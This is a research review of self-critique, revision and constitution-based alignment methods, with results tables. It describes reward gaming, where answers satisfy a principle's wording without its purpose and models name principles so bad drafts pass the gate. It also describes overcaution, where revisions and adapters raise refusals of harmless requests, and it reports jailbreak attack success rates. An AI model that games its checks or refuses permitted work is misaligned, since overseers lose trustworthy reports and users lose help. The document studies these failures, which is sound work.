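For the larger models, asking directly for a revision worked about as well as asking for a critique first. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. A better answer is therefore weak evidence that the critique was accurate, so a deployer who keeps critiques as a record of why an answer changed should check them separately.

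### Why a principle may be easier to check than a proof

Checking a draft against a written principle is usually easier than checking a proof, where one false step can ruin the result and finding it may take as much skill as writing the proof. A principle such as "don't help with illegal acts" defines what the reviewer should look for, and the evidence is usually in the draft itself. A draft that recommends a hacking app, for example, clearly breaks that principle. Bai and colleagues tested this kind of judgment on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On an early set of 221 pairs, their models picked the answer people had ranked higher well over 90% of the time.

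Revision should also spoil fewer good answers when the questions are open-ended. A reply about a neighbour's wifi can change a great deal and remain acceptable, whereas changing a correct answer to an arithmetic problem nearly always makes it wrong, because the problem has only one right answer.

The advantage depends on the principle. A model can check "mention a historical event" by reading the draft, and can fix a failure by adding a sentence. "Be accurate" is harder to check because the model has to verify facts from memory. For the airline, "state the amount given in the compensation rules" is easy to check if the rules are in the prompt and very hard if they aren't.

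### How Reflect works

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a constitution to live answers without any training. A single model does all the work:

1. Answer. The model receives the user's message and the whole constitution, with an instruction to follow every principle.
2. Score. The model rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. Revise if necessary. If any score is below a threshold, the model receives the draft, the scores and the principles it failed. It writes a critique and then a new answer.

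With k principles and scores s₁ to sₖ, the gate is

revise if min(s₁, …, sₖ) < 3.

Bell and colleagues used a threshold of 3 throughout, so a score of 1 or 2 on any principle triggered a revision. The loop can repeat, but they ran it once.

In one example, a user asks Claude Haiku 3.5 for more ideas on how to take notes in lectures. The constitution has ten principles, including one to bring major events from American history into each answer and another to favour local context and community resources. In its draft, Claude describes four note-taking methods. For the Cornell method, it tells the user to divide the page into three parts and explains what to write in each. The draft ends with a remark about shorthand during the Industrial Revolution.

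Claude scores the draft 4 or 5 on eight principles, 3 on American history and 2 on local resources. The score of 2 triggers a revision. The critique recommends adding "campus-specific" resources, and the new answer refers the user to the campus learning centre, the tutoring centre and the library.

This corrects the flagged problem but introduces others. The new answer keeps the instruction to divide the page into three parts but leaves out what to write in them. It also drops the historical remark, so it has probably broken the principle on American history that the draft had just satisfied. And it includes the assumption that the user is at a university, although another principle is to avoid premature assumptions. Reflect doesn't score the revised answer unless the loop runs again, so a single round can't catch these problems.

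### Violation rates

Bell and colleagues drew 500 prompts from each of two public datasets, SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which researchers use to test how models handle harmful requests. For each dataset, they wrote a separate constitution of principles they believed the models had not been trained to follow, such as including a postcolonial critique or considering the next seven generations. GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on every principle, and they counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a violation.

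| Prompts and principles | Model | Average rating, draft | Average rating, Reflect | Violations, draft | Violations, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
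| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Every improvement is statistically significant. An average rating can hide much of the benefit. On SafeRLHF, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose by only 0.098 points, while its violations fell by more than half. (The paper's prose puts the gain below 0.01, but its tables give 0.098.)

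Reflect includes the principles in the prompt for the first draft, so it avoids the flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine, where the first prompt left out a requirement. Most of the change in behaviour still comes from that first prompt. In a separate test against the same 12 principles, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.68 without the constitution, 4.55 with it in the prompt, and 4.65 after scoring and revising. A deployer should therefore start by listing the principles in the system prompt, and add scoring and revision only if too many violations remain.

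The percentages are shares of ratings, not of answers. With 500 prompts and 12 principles there are 6,000 ratings, so GPT-4.1-mini's remaining 3.5% is 207 violations. These could fall in as few as 18 of the 500 answers or as many as 207. If each rating were an independent draw, about a third of the answers would still break at least one principle. The paper also reports only net totals, not how many violations each revision removed and how many it introduced.

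To check the judge, GPT-4.1, the team recruited 50 people online to rate a sample of answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with a person about whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time for the HH-RLHF principles and 81% for the SafeRLHF ones. Two people agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time. The judge is about as reliable as another person, but people aren't very reliable on principles like these. Agreement can also be high simply because most answers don't violate any principle.

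Random errors by the judge would largely cancel out in a comparison of drafts with revisions, but a consistent bias wouldn't. Bell and colleagues think GPT-4.1 probably favours answers that name each principle explicitly. Revision tends to add these mentions, so the judge may overstate the benefit of revision.

The loop had little effect on factual accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.7% with no principles and 95.1% with Reflect. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, its score fell from 87.6% to 85.8%, but it also scored 85.8% with the constitution in the prompt and no revision.

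### Gated against constant revision

Reflect's gate saves money by not revising answers that score well. To find out what is lost by skipping these revisions, Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine so that the model critiques every draft and then states whether the draft needs revising. They ran both methods with GPT-4.1-mini on the 12 SafeRLHF principles and on the familiar principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

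| Method | Tokens, 12 unfamiliar principles | Violations | Tokens, 3 familiar principles | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Critique every draft, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Critique every draft, repeated | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

On the unfamiliar principles, one round of constant critique left about half as many violations as Reflect and used about twice as many tokens. Further rounds nearly tripled the token count for a small additional gain. On the familiar principles, constant critique used almost eight times as many tokens as Reflect and more than doubled the original violation rate.

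The gain condition for self-correction predicts this pattern, since a model that already follows its principles has few violations to fix and many good responses that revision could make worse. Critique and revision certainly use more compute, but the evidence that they cause harm is thin. The percentages match 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations out of 1,500 ratings, and a rise from 4 to 9 could easily be chance.

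Besides the gate, the adapted Self-Refine also differs from Reflect in its prompts, which include worked examples and a much stricter scoring scale. These differences may account for some of its success on the unfamiliar principles. Running Reflect's own revision prompt on every draft would isolate the effect of the gate. Another useful comparison would generate several drafts with the same number of tokens as Reflect and keep the one with the best scores.

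A longer constitution makes the gate less selective. Let u be the chance that the model wrongly gives a low score on a principle that the draft satisfies. If these errors are independent, the chance of revising a draft that satisfies all k principles is

1 − (1 − u)ᵏ.

If u is 2%, the model would needlessly revise about 6% of good drafts under three principles and 22% under twelve. Bell and colleagues report that such false alarms are common in Reflect's self-scoring. A deployer can reduce them by lowering the threshold or by scoring only the principles that matter for the request, but either change will let more real violations through.

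### Unfamiliar principles and unfamiliar inputs

Reflect mainly tests whether a model can follow principles unlike those in its post-training. Its prompts are much less unusual, since both datasets are public and their questions about harassment or children's chores resemble ones that developers have long used in training. The airline has the opposite problem, because its passengers may send unusual messages even though its principles are ordinary.

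A model can handle an unfamiliar principle by reading it and comparing it with the draft, but an unfamiliar input that misled the model while drafting can mislead it again during review. Sometimes the draft reveals the problem anyway. If a disguised request tricks a model into writing instructions for fraud, the instructions may be in plain language, and the reviewing model can recognise them without seeing through the disguise. But if the model answers a question about compensation with a clear explanation of refunds, nothing in the explanation itself shows the mistake.

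*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026), which uses criminal law as the constitution, comes closest to a test on unfamiliar inputs. The team chose 1,000 adversarial prompts because recent models already refuse the blunt requests in older datasets. A classifier assigned each prompt to one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model answered with no guidance, then critiqued its answer against the relevant articles of the French Penal Code and revised it once. For comparison, the team ran four rounds of critique and revision with the principles from Constitutional AI. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was harmful.

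| Model | Harmful drafts | After four rounds with general principles | After one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

Reviewing a draft can repair failures on prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The legal version was faster, taking 32 to 48 seconds per prompt compared with 71 to 151. Gemini, the second judge, judged more answers harmful than GPT-5 did but ranked the methods in the same order.

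It is less clear that the legal articles made the difference. The accompanying revision prompt also forbids harmful content in "a fictional or creative context", which adversarial prompts often use to disguise a request. Delage and colleagues also picked some of the articles to suit the kinds of request in their test dataset, and left out prompts that fitted none of the five themes. They did not test the same revision prompt without the articles, which would show how much the articles contributed. They also did not try putting the articles in the first prompt, although putting Reflect's constitution there produced most of its gain.

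The study has no matching set of familiar prompts, so it can't show whether revision works better or worse when inputs are unusual. It also used no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how often revision spoils a good answer. One of its scores was supposed to penalise answers that became safe but useless. But in every row of the results, that score is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so usefulness doesn't seem to have affected it.

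Feedback from other models may work better than self-critique on such prompts. In *RedDebate* (2025), models that debated one another's answers and kept a memory of earlier lessons gave safer responses than models that revised against randomly chosen principles. Debate also turned some safe answers into unsafe ones, and one format did so more often than the others.

None of these studies ran the same critique-and-revision loop on both familiar requests and reworded versions of them, counting separately how many responses it fixed and how many it broke. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the loop still works on unfamiliar inputs.

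### What the instruction does inside the model

Several teams have studied moral self-correction, in which a model revises its text in response to a general instruction such as "make this respectful", with no other feedback. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in six models with 2.6 to 7 billion weights. Each model completed a sentence and then revised its completion.

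For each model they computed two directions. The prompt-induced shift, ℓ, is the average activation over the revised text minus the average over the draft. The steering vector, μ, is the average activation on non-toxic texts minus the average on toxic ones. They then measured how closely the directions align:

cosine similarity = (ℓ · μ)/(‖ℓ‖ ‖μ‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Instructions to remove toxicity moved the activations towards the non-toxic side, and instructions to add it moved them the other way. The alignment was clearly stronger than for random directions or for a neutral instruction to be more concise. It also held with steering vectors built from a different collection of texts.

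Lee and colleagues then added the shift directly to the activations of six models that had received no instruction to revise. In all six, toxicity fell further than it had with the instruction. This is good evidence that moving the activations in that direction is enough to change the output. It doesn't prove that instructions work only in this way, and the models were completing sentences, which is much simpler than answering a passenger.

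This explanation fits Bai and colleagues' finding that inaccurate critiques still led to safer revisions. If the instruction pushes the text towards harmless language, the model doesn't have to identify the fault correctly. The explanation also suggests that the instruction determines whether revisions become more or less harmful. Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.57 to 0.19 after one instruction to clean up the text. It rose from 0.02 to 0.78 after one that demanded abuse, but only to 0.12 after a milder request for toxic text.

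Bell and colleagues had more reassuring results when they replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in Reflect's constitution. The answers became more combative, but none of those they inspected complied with truly harmful requests. They tested a complete assistant on requests it would normally refuse, where safety training probably does more to counteract the changed constitution.

Repeating the instruction soon stops helping. Lee and colleagues found that nearly the whole effect came in the first round, with Qwen's toxicity falling only from 0.19 to 0.15 over the next three. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also found that performance levelled off, within six rounds on average for removing toxicity and after one for multiple-choice tests. They attribute this to the activations stabilising and the model becoming more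 certain of its answer. But their first instruction was attached to the original question, so the first-round gain on multiple-choice tests came from a better first prompt, not from revising an answer. When they inserted an immoral instruction between moral ones, the activations immediately became more toxic, so the earlier moral rounds gave no lasting protection.

Two other papers are more sceptical. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) calls the correction superficial, partly because models may add suitable text without removing toxic phrases. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models lack moral sensitivity and use outside feedback poorly. Both claims are compatible with a measurable shift in activations, because such a shift can improve the wording without improving the model's understanding of what is wrong.

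### Small models

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 355 million to 70 billion weights on questions that invite stereotypes. All those with at least 3.8 billion weights improved when instructed to avoid bias. Researchers had previously thought that moral self-correction needed about 22 billion. The 1-billion model didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

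The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, had been through safety training and beat the much larger Llama 2 models on one of the two benchmarks, so size isn't the only factor. The threshold is also rough, because the team tested nothing between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues got clear reductions in toxicity from models with 2.6 and 3 billion parameters, though on a different task.

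The more specific instruction "Avoid gender stereotypes for a given occupation" generally worked better than a general request to avoid bias. Telling the model to use the pronoun "they" gave perfect scores at 3.8 billion weights and above, but that instruction reveals the correct answer. When the instruction asked for biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights became more biased on every test.

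Full critique and revision can work in small models too. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, gained 0.51 points from Reflect, compared with 0.07 for the full-sized GPT-4.1, which had less room to improve. But a small model may leave many failures uncorrected. With legal articles, the share of harmful answers fell by 73% for Mistral 7B and by more than 90% for Qwen and Gemini.

### Vague and conflicting principles

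A principle helps only if the model can tell when a draft breaks it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Preferences* that "helpful, honest and harmless" may be too general to guide a model without further interpretation. "Treat passengers fairly" has the same weakness. "If the airline cancelled the flight, state the compensation before offering a voucher" gives the model something specific to check.

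Principles derived from past conversations can be mistaken or incomplete. In one example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user writes nonsense words and two draft replies ask for clarification. The human rater preferred the second because the first sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might have concluded that users want more detail. Ordinary conversations also contain few examples of rare harms or of failures the model already avoids. An airline that wrote its constitution from last month's complaints could therefore leave out the mistakes it most needs to prevent. The paper proposes recording people's reasons for their choices and asking them separately what they want from AI.

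Principles can also conflict. One of Bell and colleagues' example constitutions requires the model to consider all cultural perspectives and to keep its answers concise. In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun, and the model scores its draft 2 for perspectives. The revision adds a paragraph on cultural attitudes to guns, which makes the answer longer. Reflect's gate has no order of priority, since a low score on any principle triggers a revision. A deployer should state which principle takes priority, for instance that accuracy comes before brevity, and test requests where the principles conflict.

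### Answers that only look compliant

A revision can satisfy the wording of a principle without serving its purpose. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, a parent is working out a chore chart with Mistral 7B, and the judge gives the draft a 1 because it contains no American history. The revision suggests teaching the child about responsibility through the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad, which would probably raise the judge's score, though few parents would think it a better answer.

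Automatic scores can miss much worse failures than this. Lee and colleagues illustrate detoxification with a sentence about punching and kicking a child. After one revision, the sentence still describes punching the child but continues with the victim's fear instead of the attacker's rage. Its toxicity score nonetheless falls from 0.98 to 0.001, which would look like a near-perfect correction to anyone who judged the method by that score alone.

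The same weakness can let bad drafts through the gate. Bell and colleagues found that Reflect sometimes worked less well with models they had fine-tuned on its own revised answers. They suggest that these models had learned to mention principles by name, so bad drafts got good scores and were not revised. To catch this, a deployer can have people read a sample of the drafts that pass the gate as well as those that fail it. The reviewers should judge whether each answer serves the user before they see the list of principles.

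### Refusing too much

A model can easily satisfy a principle by removing everything that might break it. Besides the fall in helpfulness scores, Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their models harsh towards users or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Delage and colleagues had a similar problem with live revision. Early answers could be so strict that they seemed almost rude, so the team added an instruction to be kind and steer the user towards something useful.

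Revision doesn't have to end in refusal. Bai and colleagues report that their revised answers were rarely evasive and usually engaged with sensitive subjects. One of Reflect's constitutions forbids outright refusals. But none of these studies reports how often revision turns a good answer to a harmless question into a refusal.

A deployer can measure this with harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. The airline's constitution might forbid helping anyone get around security, and a passenger might ask how to carry insulin needles through the checkpoint. If the draft explains the rules correctly and the revision tells her to contact the airport, the loop has made a good answer worse, even though neither version violates a principle.

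## Training the model to correct itself

A better review prompt helps little when a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH benchmark, then asked it to correct any error. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model fixed only about 10% of its wrong answers and replaced 30% of its right ones with wrong ones.

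Instructions in a prompt can also lose their influence in a long conversation, and every review uses extra tokens. A developer who can change the weights can train the model either to review its drafts better or to answer well enough that no review is needed.

### The corrector's own distribution shift

A model that corrects answers receives two things as input, the question x and a first answer y₁. Suppose a developer collects first answers from the old model, pairs them with good corrections, and trains on the result. Write π(y₁|x) for the probability that a model gives the answer y₁ to the question x. The training and deployment inputs then have the probabilities

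P(x, y₁) = P(x)·π_old(y₁|x) and Q(x, y₁) = P(x)·π_new(y₁|x).

Even if users keep asking the same questions, P and Q differ as soon as training changes the model's first answers, because the model then has to correct different mistakes from the ones it learned from.

Kumar and colleagues tested two supervised methods on MATH. STaR trains the model only on conversations in which it corrected itself. Pair-SFT matches a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and trains the model to write the right one after the wrong one. SCoRe is the team's own method. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the shares of changed answers the team reports.

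| Training | First answer | After revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Pair-SFT mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. To find out why the model didn't fix more errors, the team tested it throughout training on first answers from the original model and on its own first answers. It kept getting better at correcting the original model's answers, even for problems outside the training set, but got worse at correcting its own.

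The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. A developer who tests a corrector only on stored errors could therefore release one that makes answers worse in deployment.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

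Reinforcement learning can remove this shift because the current model writes new first answers throughout training, so it practises correcting the mistakes it makes at that point.

It doesn't solve a second problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. A model can earn a high reward by improving its answer on the second attempt, or by writing the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Both work equally well on the training problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the second. SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this:

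1. Train the second answer and hold the first one still. The reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model therefore still has mistakes to practise on.
2. Train both answers, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

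With α = 2, the model gets a total reward of 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Because fixing a mistake earns more than answering correctly twice, the model could learn to begin with a mistake. There's no sign of this on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were correct with or without the bonus.

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH is the difference between the original model, which lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and SCoRe, which gained 4.4. Most of the gain therefore comes from revision no longer lowering accuracy. A more demanding comparison is with reinforcement learning that rewards only a single answer, which reached 61.8% without any revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final score. That difference is only 13 of the 500 test problems, so it could be due to chance.

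Other results are more convincing. After SCoRe training on one set of programming problems, a model's accuracy on a different set, HumanEval, rose from 52.4% on its first answers to 64.6% on its second. SCoRe also beat majority voting at equal compute, which many prompting methods fail to do. On MATH, a majority vote over 32 independent solutions to each problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions followed by a revision of each raised it by 10.5.

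Training requires a way to check answers automatically, but the finished model doesn't need one. An airline could check compensation amounts this way, but not whether a reply is clear or considerate. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so further rounds may help less.

### Why inserted errors don't work

It would take less compute to insert errors into correct solutions and train the model to fix them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training examples, they replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the right step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training objective so that the model would learn to recognise errors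 without learning to make them.

For comparison, they trained the same base models on clean solutions only and collected the errors that these models made naturally. They then gave the error-trained models solutions that stopped just after an inserted or a natural error:

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
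| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The team designed the inserted errors after studying natural ones, so a lack of realism is an unlikely explanation. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, they generated 10,000 inserted errors at the same step. Depending on the model, between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared word for word among the inserted ones, so covering the right errors was not enough.

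The context of the error may matter more, because an inserted error can land on a step that the model would otherwise have got right, whereas a natural error is a step that was likely under a closely related model. Wu and colleagues found that models often announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again, which suggests that it was still the most likely continuation. Tsui's models also corrected inserted errors much more easily than natural ones.

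The method did raise Sudoku accuracy by roughly 10 points for two of the three models, but the gains on multiplication were under 5 points. These are very small models and toy tasks, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat success on inserted errors as evidence of self-correction.

### When the model lacks the underlying ability

Reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour when it occurs, so there is little to reward if a model almost never corrects itself successfully. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this in Korean, where models are much worse at correcting mathematical errors than in English. When prompted, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 67.8% of faulty solutions in English but only 34.7% in Korean.

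The team first applied reinforcement learning to models as they were. They then tried tuning the models beforehand, changing only 100 neurons that were important for processing Korean. The tuning examples were solutions with corrections that began in English, moved to a mixture, and ended in Korean. In both cases they measured how often the final model corrected 100 solutions that it had previously got wrong:

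| Model | Test in Korean | Reinforcement learning only | Tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 exception to the model already solving most GSM8K problems without correction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, which consisted of problems the model had failed.

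The large percentages overstate the practical benefit. Every solution in the test was wrong, so it measures how often the model fixes wrong solutions but not how often it breaks correct ones. The errors were also a fixed set from before reinforcement learning, and Pair-SFT did well on errors of that kind but failed on its own errors. Ordinary accuracy rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points after tuning and reinforcement learning, compared with 0.2 to 3.4 points after reinforcement learning alone. Some of the improvement may come from seeing examples of correction during tuning rather than from better handling of Korean.

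The study still supports teaching a model to understand its inputs before training it to correct itself. If the airline's model misreads hurried French messages, training it to review its answers probably won't help much until it can understand the messages.

### Training a model to apply new principles

SCoRe needs answers that can be marked right or wrong. Responses can rarely be marked this way against written principles, and a deployer may want to change the principles without retraining. In Reflect, a prompted model reviews its draft against whatever principles the deployer supplies. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this in a single response. The response contains a draft, a short evaluation, a decision to keep or revise the draft and, if necessary, a critique and a new version.

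Training has two phases:

1. Supervised examples. The untrained model writes a draft under 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125. GPT-4.1 then supplies the evaluation, decision, critique and revision. Two-thirds of the examples contain a revision, to encourage the model to try.
2. Reinforcement learning. The model now writes the whole response, and a model judge compares its draft with the original model's answer and its revision with its own draft.

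Let J(a, b) be 1 if the judge prefers a, 0 for a tie and −1 if it prefers b. In simplified form, the main part of the reward is

w₁·J(draft, original answer) + w₂·J(revision, draft) + w₃·2·[both comparisons won],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights. Smaller pieces of the design reward the right format and a high rank among several responses to the same prompt, and penalise length beyond 512 tokens. Without the first comparison, the model could raise its reward by writing bad drafts that are easy to improve.

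The supervised phase has the shift described above, since all its drafts come from the untrained model. The second phase, reinforcement learning, uses the model's own drafts instead. For Tulu 3 8B, one of five models in the study, supervised training alone produced answers that beat the original model's in 78.2% of comparisons when both models had the principles in their prompts. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 94.7%. The figure was 89.2% when the original Tulu replaced a stronger model as the judge during training, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on a strong judge. That version still began with GPT-4.1's examples.

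Bell and colleagues tested all five models on 16 principles that they had kept out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answer followed the principles better. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the principles in a system prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with an adapted, prompted version of Reflect. They also won most comparisons in finance and medicine, which were absent from training:

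| Model | Finance, against system prompt | Finance, against prompted Reflect | Medicine, against system prompt | Medicine, against prompted Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 73.2% | 71.8% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62.7% | 57.2% | 82.9% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% | 59.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 82.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 85.7% |

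The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so Mistral's 51.5% ± 5.0 in finance is consistent with no improvement over a system prompt. But in a separate count, Mistral had significantly fewer outright violations of the principles in both domains, so training may have removed some bad failures without improving the typical answer. Among the other models, only Tulu had a significant reduction in both domains.

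A developer could instead train a model on fixed principles with Constitutional AI. The team trained Olmo 3 7B this way and then gave it the new principles in its system prompt. Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons against it on the held-out principles, 72.4% in medicine and 59.0% in finance.

### Do people agree, and why are the answers longer?

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people. The majority preferred the Reflect-Reasoning answer in 85.3% of comparisons, while the judge chose it in 91.3%. The judge probably favours Reflect-Reasoning a little too often, but the direction of the result holds. People preferred the trained model to prompted Reflect in 75% of 76 comparisons. The check covers answers from only one model, which the paper names as Tulu in one place and Olmo 3 7B in another, so it can't confirm the weaker results for Mistral.

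Length is a bigger concern. The trained models' final answers averaged 568 tokens, double the 284 from prompted Reflect. Much of the increase came from Qwen, whose answers were 163% longer, but even Tulu's were 64% longer. Some of the extra text is useful. The trained models refused about as often as prompted Reflect, but 91% of their refusals offered an alternative, compared with 73% for prompted Reflect.

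The team also checked whether the judge favoured longer answers. Among cases where both methods revised, win rates were similar when the trained model's answer was the shorter one. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the judge's preference, but a passenger who wants one compensation figure may still dislike an answer twice as long.

The trained models also revised much more often, in over 90% of cases, while prompted Reflect revised between 21% and 99% of drafts, depending on the model. Restricting the comparison to cases where both revised gives a better idea of whether the revisions themselves improved:

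| Model | Win rate, all cases | Win rate, both revised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% ± 5.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% ± 10.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% ± 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% ± 3.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% ± 3.9 |

Training clearly improved the revisions for Mistral and Tulu. For the two Olmo models, most of the advantage may come from revising more often, which a deployer could achieve by telling the prompted version to revise every draft. The comparison is imperfect because the drafts that prompted Reflect revised may differ from the rest.

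A model that revises nearly every answer is barely selecting which ones to revise. That may be reasonable on the study's test prompts, many of which were meant to provoke bad answers. Bell and colleagues don't report how often the model revises good answers to ordinary questions, or how often it makes them worse.

### Constitutional adapters

Another approach skips the review step and trains the principles into an adapter, which is a small attachment to the model. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice, and others were stories about an AI character that follows the principles. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

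They trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and a second one on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. Then they subtracted the second from the first. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the modified model uses

W + α(ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control),

where each ΔW is the change learned by one adapter and α sets the strength. Subtraction removes effects that both collections share, such as their style. It also removes a hidden harm, because the control adapter made the model easier to jailbreak in most tests, even though its training documents were harmless. A second version, the steering adapter, changes the model's activations instead of its weights.

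On short prompts, the adapters protected Qwen3.5-4B about as well as a system prompt did. To test longer inputs, Lowet and Kurzeja put text from old books between the system prompt and an attack. The system prompt's protection shrank as the text got longer, and eventually the model did worse than one with no system prompt. The adapters kept working, probably because they act on every token and don't depend on attention to a distant instruction. This test used only one family of attacks.

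The adapters also did better against attacks that build up over several turns. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the adapters' results averaged over three training runs:

| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety instructions in system prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Shortened constitution in system prompt | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| LoRA adapter | 75.3% | 58.8% |
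| Steering adapter | 83.9% | 51.0% |

The adapters beat the system prompts by a wide margin, but at least half the attacks still succeeded. The adapters did much better in a simulated office where the model could leak embarrassing information, reducing the leak rate from 39.3% to at most about 6%.

The training makes the model much less useful to ordinary users. Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, averaged over two tests. On one of these, OR-Bench-Hard, refusals had little room to rise because the unmodified model already refused 76.4% of requests. On the other, XSTest, refusals rose from 5.0% to between 12% and 40% with the LoRA adapter, depending on the training run. With the same adapter, average scores fell from 45.8% to 25% for coding and from 78.3% to 64% for tool calls. The steering adapter lowered the coding score less, but lowered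 the tool-call score about as much.

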